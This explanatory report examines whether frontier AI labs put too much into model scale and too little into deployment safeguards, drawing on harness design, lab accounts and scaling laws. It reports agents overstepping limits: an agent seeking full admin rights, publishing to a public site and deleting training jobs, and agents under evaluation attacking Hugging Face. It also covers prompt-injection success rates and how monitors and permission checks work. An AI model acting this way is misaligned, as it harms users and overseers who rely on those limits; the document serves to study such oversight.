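# Frontier AI labs' incentives to favour model scale over deployment design

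## What is the difference between a model and the system it runs in?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each lab has to divide its computing power, money and staff between making its models more capable and designing the systems they run in. Designing a system includes deciding which files and networks a model can reach, who watches it, which steps need a person's approval, and what staff do when something goes wrong. A common claim is that investors, press coverage and benchmark rankings (league tables of test scores) lead labs to put too much into the model and too little into safety in actual use. Testing this claim requires a clear distinction between a model and the system around it, which is harder to draw than it seems.

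### From training to customers

A model is a function that a computer has learned from data. It takes in context, as text, images or video, and produces an output. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives roughly this definition. The model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections in a neural network.

Labs produce the weights in stages. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous body of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. In post-training, the lab uses example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, such as fixing a bug, a grader scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Labs use the same methods to shape the model's behaviour,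 for instance to make it refuse certain requests. The weights then stay fixed, and the lab runs copies of them on its chips to answer customers, which is called inference. Research compute is the computing power used to develop models, and serving compute is the computing power used to run finished models for customers.

Model scale means the compute, data and parameters (the number of weights) that go into training a model, including reinforcement learning. Defining scale as size alone would leave out much of what the labs now work on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. This extra computation is hard to classify. A model that writes out more intermediate steps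 before its answer often gives a better answer with no change to its weights, but for customers those steps run on serving compute. A growing bill for serving compute therefore doesn't by itself show that a lab is spending more on safeguards.

### What surrounds a coding agent

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a good example because OpenAI has published so much about it. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and sorts every harness into the same seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety and permissions, the coordination of sub-agents, and extensions.

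*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, describes the loop using the example of a user who asks for a diagram in a project's documentation. The harness puts the request into a prompt, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

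A model only produces tokens. Software outside the model carries out the actions they specify, such as changing files or sending messages. Most safeguards operate after the model outputs a request and before the software executes it.

Isolation and permission are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for Codex users, describes the sandbox as a boundary that the operating system enforces. By default, commands that Codex runs on a user's machine can write only inside the current workspace and cannot reach the network. The approval policy determines when Codex must stop and get the user's consent, for example before it edits a file outside the workspace. A permission can be much weaker than a boundary. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's manual mode uses a permission prompt to limit writing to the working folder, so a command that the user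 approves can still write anywhere the user's account can.

The Codex harness also inserts a description of the sandbox into the prompt. The same rule therefore exists both as text that the model processes and as a limit in the operating system, which enforces it even when the model's output goes against the text. Bolin points out, however, that the sandbox covers Codex's own command tool, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

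*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes further rules that the company's staff work under. Administrators set requirements that users cannot override. A network policy lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Login credentials stay in the operating system's secure store. Command rules allow harmless commands, such as viewing a proposed code change, and block dangerous ones or hold them for approval.

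*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests that human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers caught it. The rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. These are Anthropic's own figures in support of its own product change, and the testers might have taken more care on their own projects. Still, the gap is very large, and it came from changing only the reviewer while the agent's model stayed the same.

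Codex has a similar option, Auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that would otherwise interrupt the user. This second model is part of the deployment system, which includes the agent's model, its harness, permissions and monitoring, and the people who oversee it. The second model is separate from the agent's model and can block an action regardless of what the agent's model outputs.

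Logs record the user's prompts, approval decisions, the results of tool calls, and the network connections that the policy allowed or refused. At OpenAI, when security software raises an alert about Codex, an AI triage agent reviews these logs and passes its analysis to the security team, who separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from cases that need escalation. Customers' logs are not exported unless they turn this feature on. The safety of a deployment system therefore depends partly on people outside the lab, who often choose convenience. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

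Staged release limits how many people a mistake can reach. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the classifier as a research preview on a single plan. Months later, the company made it the default for individual and team subscribers, while enterprise customers still had to opt in. Incident response covers what happens after a failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model after failures that its tests had missed, built new tests and a monitor that follows whole sessions, then restored limited access.

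Very little of this machinery is necessary to complete a task. The smallest harness that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code. Its developers report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times its size, though the figures are self-reported and come from different models and dates. Harness design can raise a score. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) recounts that the same model can do markedly better after engineers redesign its interface. However, permissions, recovery and logging mostly do not raise scores.

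### Two failures, and where the safeguards sit

If a chatbot gives a user usable help with a biological weapon, the failure is complete once the user receives the answer, and a sandbox can't prevent it. Model-level safety includes training the model to refuse such requests and testing, before release, how much dangerous help it can give. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Labs therefore add deployment-level safeguards: filters on questions and answers, limits on who can use sensitive functions, and monitoring for accounts that keep trying. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this layering defence-in-depth.

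An agent that acts beyond its task does damage through its actions, so the system has many more chances to intervene. Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices in which the classifier stopped such an agent. In one, an employee asked for read-only billing access to a cloud account, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In the third, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software in a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.

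Better training might have prevented these attempts, for instance by making the model more likely to check with the user first. Outside the model, an account without the power to grant administrative roles would have blocked the first action, and a network policy that excluded the public site would have blocked the publication. Neither control depends on knowing why the agent went wrong. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic making the same point about credentials, which cannot leak from a sandbox they never enter, whether the cause is a user, the model or an attacker. Hard limits can also fail. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs because of failures at trust boundaries and along network routes that the rules permitted.

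Agent safety depends on the model as well as the system it runs in. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, ran 72 scenarios of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and in 5.83% with Auto-review switched on, a reduction of about two thirds. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded in 0.09% of attempts with permission checks off. On this test, the choice of model reduced successful attacks more than the safeguard did. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation, which left out the safeguards built into both companies' own browser products, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

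### Deployment starts before release

For safety purposes, deployment has to include a lab's internal use of a model and the environments in which the lab trains and tests its agents, although the word ordinarily refers to release to customers. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the research organisation METR in January 2025, lists risks that arise before release. Thieves may steal a model's weights, employees may misuse it, and an agent may pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training. A lab that tests a model only just before public release has already been exposed to these risks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from the summer of 2026, OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability, after an incident in which agents under evaluation attacked the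 AI company Hugging Face.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare the labs' practice with the safety case, a structured argument, familiar from nuclear power and aviation, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Developers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues object that in much of the work on frontier AI, developers argue for safety only at release, on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and test flights are one step among many. On this view, nobody can certify a model as safe without considering the system it runs in, since the same weights may be acceptable inside a closed sandbox and dangerous when given an administrator's password.

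### The claim in three parts

The common claim about the labs combines three statements: that they put the model first, that funding, press coverage and benchmarks cause them to do so, and that safety in deployment is short of resources as a result. Each needs its own evidence, because even without pressure from investors, a lab might put the model first for good reasons or neglect its safeguards out of inexperience.

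If labs gave research far more compute and staff than deployment design, or kept release dates fixed while safeguards were unfinished, that would be evidence that they put the model first. Holding back finished models until the controls were ready, or expanding teams for monitoring and containment, would be evidence against it. Comparing spending can mislead, because a training run costs far more than a permission system. A lab could spend a hundred times more on training than on safeguards and still have every safeguard it knows how to build.

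The causal claim is harder to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed before risk management, but this is expert judgement and doesn't identify the source of the pressure. Better evidence would be a lab changing its behaviour after the pressure changes, such as shortening its testing when a rival announces a launch. Financing terms that reward capability, or internal documents that give a ranking as the reason for a decision, would also be better evidence. The explanation would be weaker if labs with very different funding and publicity divided their resources in the same way, or if the labs' choices made sense without any such pressure, because customers want better models or because better models are safer.

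One workable standard is that safety in deployment is underfunded if further spending on safeguards would prevent more harm than it costs, including harm to outsiders. Evidence of a shortfall includes incidents that known and affordable measures would have stopped, and safeguards that a lab planned and then left without staff. Incidents that nobody knew how to prevent are instead evidence of missing knowledge, which more funding can remedy only slowly. Claude Code's approval prompts are hard to classify because the safeguard was switched on, but about 86% of testers in the vendor's study still approved the dangerous command.

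## Where do the labs' compute, money and staff go?

Compute is the largest cost at Anthropic, the first stand-alone frontier lab to publish its accounts. Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, so it first had to issue a prospectus, a document that sets out its finances and risks. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027, so outsiders know about its spending mostly from leaked documents and estimates based on them.

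### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in 2025 operating expenses on compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, so the company spent about $1.60 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar it took in. Reporters saw a draft of the prospectus in September 2026, a month before the public version.

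The public version, filed on 26 October, added figures for the first half of 2026. The Indian Express (2026) reports compute and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion for those six months, or 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier. Total operating costs for each half-year equal revenue plus the operating loss.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Total operating costs | Compute's share of costs |
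|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16bn | $2.33bn | $3.30bn | 71% |
| All of 2025 | $4.6bn | $7.33bn | $12.65bn | 58% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3bn | $8.95bn | $17.0bn | 53% |

More than half of the fall in compute's share in the last column comes from growth in Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership costs, not from a shift of money to other work such as safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that these costs rose from $120 million to $3.2 billion in a year, mostly because the company pays fees to the cloud providers that resell Claude. Without those costs, compute's share falls only from 73% to 65%. The half-year net loss of $80.7 billion is also a poor guide to spending, because $72.4 billion of it comes from revaluing financial instruments that convert into shares.

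These sums grow so fast that yearly figures soon go out of date. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from a nonprofit that tracks the industry, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Percentages can mislead at such rates, because a safety team whose share of Anthropic's compute halved over a year would still end the year with about twice as much compute.

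The compute line in the accounts covers chips, data centres and power, both for training models and for running them for customers. How a lab splits its compute between the two can only be estimated.

### Experiments, training runs and serving

The most detailed estimate concerns OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it put the full research cost at $2 billion. Because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, Epoch combined the two into about $5 billion for research and development, compared with $1.8 billion for serving customers.

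Epoch then estimated how much of the $5 billion went into final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, the largest of these models, it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price of a chip. Its ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 an hour. The low values together give a cost of about $130 million, and the high values give about $1.2 billion. For most other models, Epoch estimated the number of arithmetic operations in training and converted it into a cost. For reasoning models such as o1, its range was 1% to 30% of the compute used to train the model they were built on.

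Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million, or roughly 10% of the $5 billion it spent on research and development compute. The other 90% paid for scaling experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and other development work. OpenAI therefore spent far more on finding out what to train and how than on the final runs. The $5 billion presumably includes safety research, but the investor documents, as reported, did not list it.

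The estimate has two weaknesses. The documents contained projections for the last quarter of the year. They also presumably left out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, in which case serving took a larger share of total spending on OpenAI's models than the $1.8 billion suggests.

A lab can use less compute in a model's final training run without putting less effort into capability. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Spending on serving models to users grew even faster. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025, and Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) expected OpenAI's cloud bill for that year to exceed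 $15 billion. If both forecasts were right, research's share of the bill fell from about 74% in 2024 to at most 60% in 2025.

Epoch AI has made the same split for three other developers: Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. For Anthropic, it relied on press reports of the company's projections. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese labs, are more reliable because both companies went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts.

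| Lab and period | Research compute | Serving compute | Research as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0bn | $1.8bn | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142m | $38m | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183m | $9m | 95% |

Anthropic's prospectus allows a partial check of Epoch's estimates. Epoch's two compute figures add up to $6.8 billion, within 10% of the $7.33 billion Anthropic later reported. Epoch put total expenses at $9.7 billion, which was nearly $3 billion too low. The compute split is therefore plausible, but the $2.9 billion Epoch left for staff and everything else looks much too small.

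All four labs put more compute into research than into serving, although they differ enormously in size and Western press coverage. This is only weak evidence against the idea that press coverage causes the tilt towards research, because MiniMax and Z.ai were also courting investors, and a young company with few customers needs little compute for serving anyway. The split between research and serving is also different from the split between capability and safety, since alignment research counts as research and a filter on customers' questions runs on serving compute.

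### The 6% estimate

Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. This is the only recent figure for safety's share, and it comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The paper proposes that labs report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they allocate compute.

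Safety here includes alignment, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Many jobs serve both safety and capability, so the estimate depends on how the company classifies them. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that Anthropic counted compute as capability when it advanced both equally. That rule lowers the safety estimate for the week measured, and the company calls it conservative.

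Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, and the press has given it three different meanings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research of any kind. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. Soni, Infobae, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) all report that 12% of the compute used for research by AI agents went to safety.

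The last reading is almost certainly right. Anthropic calls both estimates conservative because it counted dual-purpose work as capability. That makes sense only if both numbers measure safety, since the way Anthropic sorted safety from capability would not change the 12% if it were the amount of research done by AI. The Bloomberg version has the right numbers, but it applies them to all of the company's computing instead of only research compute. It also replaces a range of safety research with monitoring, which is a different activity.

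If safety takes 12% of agent-driven research compute and 6% of research compute overall, then agent-driven work makes up at most about half of the total, and safety's share of the rest is below 6%. That share may be lower because the rest includes the big training runs, which use a great deal of compute and count as capability work.

The dollar amount is harder to estimate, because Anthropic has not published how much of its compute went to research in 2026. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about $770 million a week. If research took between 40% and 60% of that, 6% of research compute would be worth roughly $18 million to $28 million a week, or at least about $1 billion a year. That is a lot for a field that until recently ran on small grants, though it is a small part of Anthropic's spending.

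The share was also measured over a single week, and a large training run that started or ended in that week could have changed it considerably. The week came before the transfers of staff and compute to safety that labs announced later in 2026. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators inside the company monitor such metrics, but the only figure for July is its own count.

Business Today also reports the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on expert people than on compute. This is fair, and it applies across the field. A researcher who reads transcripts of an agent's behaviour for signs of deception may need a few chips for an afternoon, while one who tests a new training method may need thousands for a week. The share of Anthropic's researchers who work on safety could therefore be much larger than 6%, or smaller.

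The Indian Express, citing Reuters' review of Anthropic's draft prospectus, reports that the company did not disclose what it spends on safety research and described the returns on this spending as unclear. It also reports that safety research competes with model development for finite compute, money and skilled researchers. The passage shows that even a lab that presents itself as unusually careful faces this trade-off. It is not an admission of neglect, because companies list as many risks as they can in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

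### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Three years earlier, in July 2023, OpenAI had promised much more. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment work. The team was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves.

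Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that his group had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. He cited about half a dozen anonymous sources with knowledge of the matter. Leike's post supports their account of a shortage, but not the exact share.

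The wording of the pledge made it hard to enforce. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI never made clear whether the team would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it at the end. The 20% also applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute then grew as fast as its spending, about threefold a year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two. OpenAI could have kept the pledge and still given alignment a smaller share of its compute than most readers would have expected from the 20% figure.

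This is the best-documented case for the claim that labs give safety too few resources, since a lab publicly set its own target and, by several accounts, missed it by a wide margin. It is weaker evidence that labs favour the model over deployment. Leike complained about products, meaning deployment to customers, and the compute OpenAI used to serve ChatGPT was unavailable to alignment researchers. The pledge also covered only research into how future models behave, so even if OpenAI had kept it in full, it would not have funded sandboxes, permission systems or staff to answer alerts.

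OpenAI's pledge and Anthropic's estimate are not directly comparable. OpenAI promised one research programme a share of all the compute it had secured, while Anthropic estimated the share of its research compute that went to several kinds of safety work. If research took 60% of Anthropic's compute, as in Epoch's estimate for 2025, 6% of research compute would be 3.6% of its total compute.

### Staff

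Writing permission rules and investigating alerts depend more on staff than on chips, so headcounts would be a better measure than compute for much of deployment design. However, headcount figures are scarcer than compute figures.

In 2025 Epoch AI counted thousands of full-time staff each at OpenAI and Anthropic, and more at Google DeepMind, but gave no number for safety staff. It now keeps a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic, which readers could use to count openings on safeguards and security teams, though a posting shows only that a lab plans to hire. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a critic of the company, gave one of the few numbers for a safety group. He told Fortune in August 2024 that departures had cut the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of very advanced AI from about 30 to about 16. That is a tiny share of OpenAI's staff, but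 the count comes from one person and concerns long-term research more than the protection of products in use.

In the Chinese labs' accounts, staff made up about 15% of MiniMax's expenses and 23% of Z.ai's, while research compute made up 45% and 59%. Anthropic's non-compute costs in 2025 were $5.3 billion, including salaries, sales, offices and everything else. A lab could double its deployment-safety staff, or cut it, without outsiders seeing a change in totals of this size.

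### Monitoring as a product cost

Monitoring is the part of deployment-level safety most likely to use large amounts of compute. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running on its main internal platform at any one time. According to Mint, an online monitor checks every action before the agent may carry it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000. A second system examines transcripts afterwards and sends about 100,000 a week to further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human.

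It is unclear from press accounts of Anthropic's estimate whether the 6% includes the computing power used for these checks. The safety work that Infobae lists is research and testing. Monitoring could reasonably be classified as safety, as overhead on the agents' research or, when it protects customers, as a product cost.

How a lab classifies its safeguards can greatly change the share of compute it reports spending on safety. An imaginary lab has 100 units of compute, 60 for research and 40 for serving. It puts 6% of its research compute, or 3.6 units, into safety, and uses another 4 units to monitor customer traffic. Safety's share of all compute is 3.6% if the lab counts the monitors as a product cost, but 7.6%, more than twice as high, if it counts them as safety. The lab could therefore raise its published share by reclassifying work without changing its safeguards. Conversely, a lab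 that integrates its safeguards thoroughly into its products might appear to spend very little on safety.

Evaluations are also hard to classify. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon examines the model, but testing whether an agent can break out of its sandbox examines the sandbox as much as the agent. A measurement like Anthropic's would count both as evaluations. Neither Anthropic's estimate nor Epoch's division into research and serving separates safeguards outside the model from work on the model itself.

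Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a finer system of accounts in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Every company would log each job on its chips in a database, with the chip-hours, user, model and type of workload. Their example separates monitoring from research, internal inference and inference for customers, and includes a misuse classifier. They designed the scheme to verify a slowdown in capabilities research, not to measure safety budgets, and they concede that companies under pressure would find loopholes in the basic version. They think stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to detect a large shift away from capabilities, but it would be poor for measuring a category as small as safety, which took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute.

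Deployment safety can also reduce a lab's sales, a cost that would not appear in any record of its compute use. Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It continues to earn money from such customers while it investigates them. At that rate, they would have brought in $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion in the first half of the year. Not all of these violations endanger anyone, but faster enforcement would mean giving up some of that revenue sooner, which would appear in the accounts as slower growth.

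## What good reasons are there to put the model first?

A lab would spend most of its compute on research, even without the influence of investors or the press, if it expected better models to bring the largest gains in both safety and revenue. That expectation may be enough to explain the labs' research-heavy budgets. There is good evidence for it, though the evidence supports some kinds of spending on models much better than others.

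### Predictable returns

A lab can usually afford only one attempt at a large training run, so it helps to know the result in advance. Researchers estimate it with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to many small training runs and extrapolate to a large one. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token.

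Hoffmann and colleagues' formula splits the loss into three terms. The first is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The second shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and the third shrinks as it trains on more tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a lab with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model only by using less data. Earlier work had suggested that a lab with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

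DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla used about four times as much data, did better on a wide range of tests and was cheaper to run. So even in 2022, the best use of more compute was to increase the training data as well as the size of the model.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found an error in one of the three methods behind this result. The original team's software had stopped searching for the best constants too early. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of points in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

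L = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If a lab divides its compute optimally between parameters and tokens, both shrinking terms fall in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.178, where 0.178 is 0.348 × 0.366 ÷ (0.348 + 0.366). Ten times as much compute multiplies both terms by 10^−0.178, so the reducible loss, meaning everything above the floor, falls by about 34%. The original constants give 30%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirms the original advice on how to divide compute.

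Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third, but at Chinchilla's size that lowers the total loss by less than 3%, because the irreducible floor makes up 1.82 of a total of about 1.97. Halving the reducible loss takes nearly fifty times the compute.

Lower loss does seem to lead to better performance, which matters because customers don't pay for lower loss itself. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow compared pretraining compute with benchmark scores across eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, then extended the trend to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. GPT-4.5's scores matched or exceeded the trend.

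Larger training runs appeal to a lab's managers because scaling laws let them forecast the gain before they pay for it. They can't make a similar forecast for doubling the monitoring staff, because nobody knows how many incidents the extra people would prevent. This predictability makes training easier to justify inside a company, but not more valuable. Scaling laws also predict only pretraining loss, which doesn't measure how likely an agent is to delete a customer's files.

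### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation are, in the end, the most effective by a large margin. Researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems because this helps during a typical project, but over a slightly longer period computation becomes much cheaper and general methods overtake those systems. In computer chess, most researchers had pursued methods based on human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search.

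Sutton was writing about research methods, but his argument applies by analogy to harnesses, which contain a lot of human knowledge about how to do a task. Engineers at Anthropic have repeatedly removed parts of their harnesses after a new model came out.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added resets to the harness. Each reset cleared the context and started a new agent with a written handover. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did not finish early, so the resets had become "dead weight".

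In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a harness in which one agent plans an application, another writes the code and a third tests it. With Opus 4.5, the coding agent worked in sprints, one feature at a time. The engineer dropped the sprints with Opus 4.6, and the agent still worked coherently for more than two hours while building a music production program.

The written instructions have shrunk too. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), a developer's comparison of two versions, shows that the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) fell from 188 lines to 169 when Sonnet 4.5 arrived. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company later removed more than 80% of the prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. For example, it replaced a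 rule to write almost no comments in code with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that older models still receive the full prompt. This suggests that the newer models made the shorter prompt possible. Willison also quotes OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6, according to which leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut costs by 33–67% in a sample of the company's internal coding tests.

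These cases are persuasive because the people who removed the structure had built it themselves, but they did not remove all of it. Performance fell when the engineer with the three-agent harness first tried to simplify it radically. The engineer kept the planner because the coding agent built less ambitious applications without it, and kept the testing agent for harder work. In the music program, the testing agent found a record button that captured no sound. The engineer concluded that the range of useful harness designs changes as models improve but does not shrink. Osmani goes further in *Agent Harness Engineering*, arguing from his own projects that a decent model with a great harness beats a great model with a bad one.

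The analogy is weakest for safeguards. Resets and sprints made up for things a model did badly, and the resets became useless as the model improved. Limits on what an agent can reach protect against things it does well. In an early design of Anthropic's hosted agent service, Claude's code ran in the same container as login credentials, so an attacker only had to get Claude to read them. Giving the credentials narrower powers would have helped, but only if Claude could do little harm with a limited credential, and that assumption gets riskier with each better model. The engineers instead put the credentials where Claude's code could not reach them, a protection that became more necessary as the model improved.

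Some of the rules Anthropic deleted from the Claude Code prompt fall in between. The company originally gave strong guidance partly to prevent worst cases such as deleted files, and it now relies more on the model's judgement. A coding evaluation could easily miss a rare destructive action, so the result is better evidence about code quality than about safety.

Sutton's bitter lesson can also support better oversight. If general models keep improving, monitors built from them should improve too, so a lab can accept the lesson and still put a separate check on its agents. For example, the classifier that replaced most of Claude Code's approval prompts is a Claude Sonnet model that reads the conversation and judges each action. Thariq Shihipar, also of the Claude Code team, told Willison that sandboxes have too many edge cases for fixed rules to handle well, so the classifier also judges requests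 to go outside the sandbox.

### One model, many products

A change to a model reaches every product that uses it. In mid-2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Big Technology that most of the company's revenue came through its API, the interface that lets other companies build its models into their own products. Anthropic cannot design the permissions and monitoring for all of those products, but if it trains a model to resist malicious instructions, each product gets some of the benefit, including those whose developers have no security staff.

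Model-level safety also helps when users turn their safeguards off, as many do. In prompt-injection tests that Anthropic commissioned, fewer than one in a thousand attack attempts on its latest models succeeded, even without permission checks. This is probably the strongest argument for model-level safety. The lab pays for the training once, while thousands of customers would each have to build and maintain their own controls.

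A flaw in the model spreads just as widely. If training leaves a model open to a particular trick, every product built on it becomes vulnerable at once, and only safeguards outside the model can contain the damage. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, so even rigorous tests of a model in isolation cannot show that a company's practices are safe.

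A lab that sells a standard software harness along with its model can improve safety for many products by changing either one. For example, when Anthropic moved credentials out of the sandbox in its hosted service, it could protect every customer of that service without retraining the model.

The leverage argument also supports safety training more than it supports scale. Compute spent on making a model better at programming makes customers safer only if it also improves the model's behaviour. Sometimes it does, as when a model stops abandoning long tasks halfway. But Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in the week it measured. Even if some of the rest made the models safer, the leverage argument can't justify the whole research budget.

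### From pretraining to reinforcement learning and inference

Hoffmann's Chinchilla formula sets a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it no longer describes how labs choose the size of their models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now train some models far beyond that ratio to get a small model that takes less compute to run. This uses more training compute than the formula would need for the same loss, but it saves compute every time a customer uses the model.

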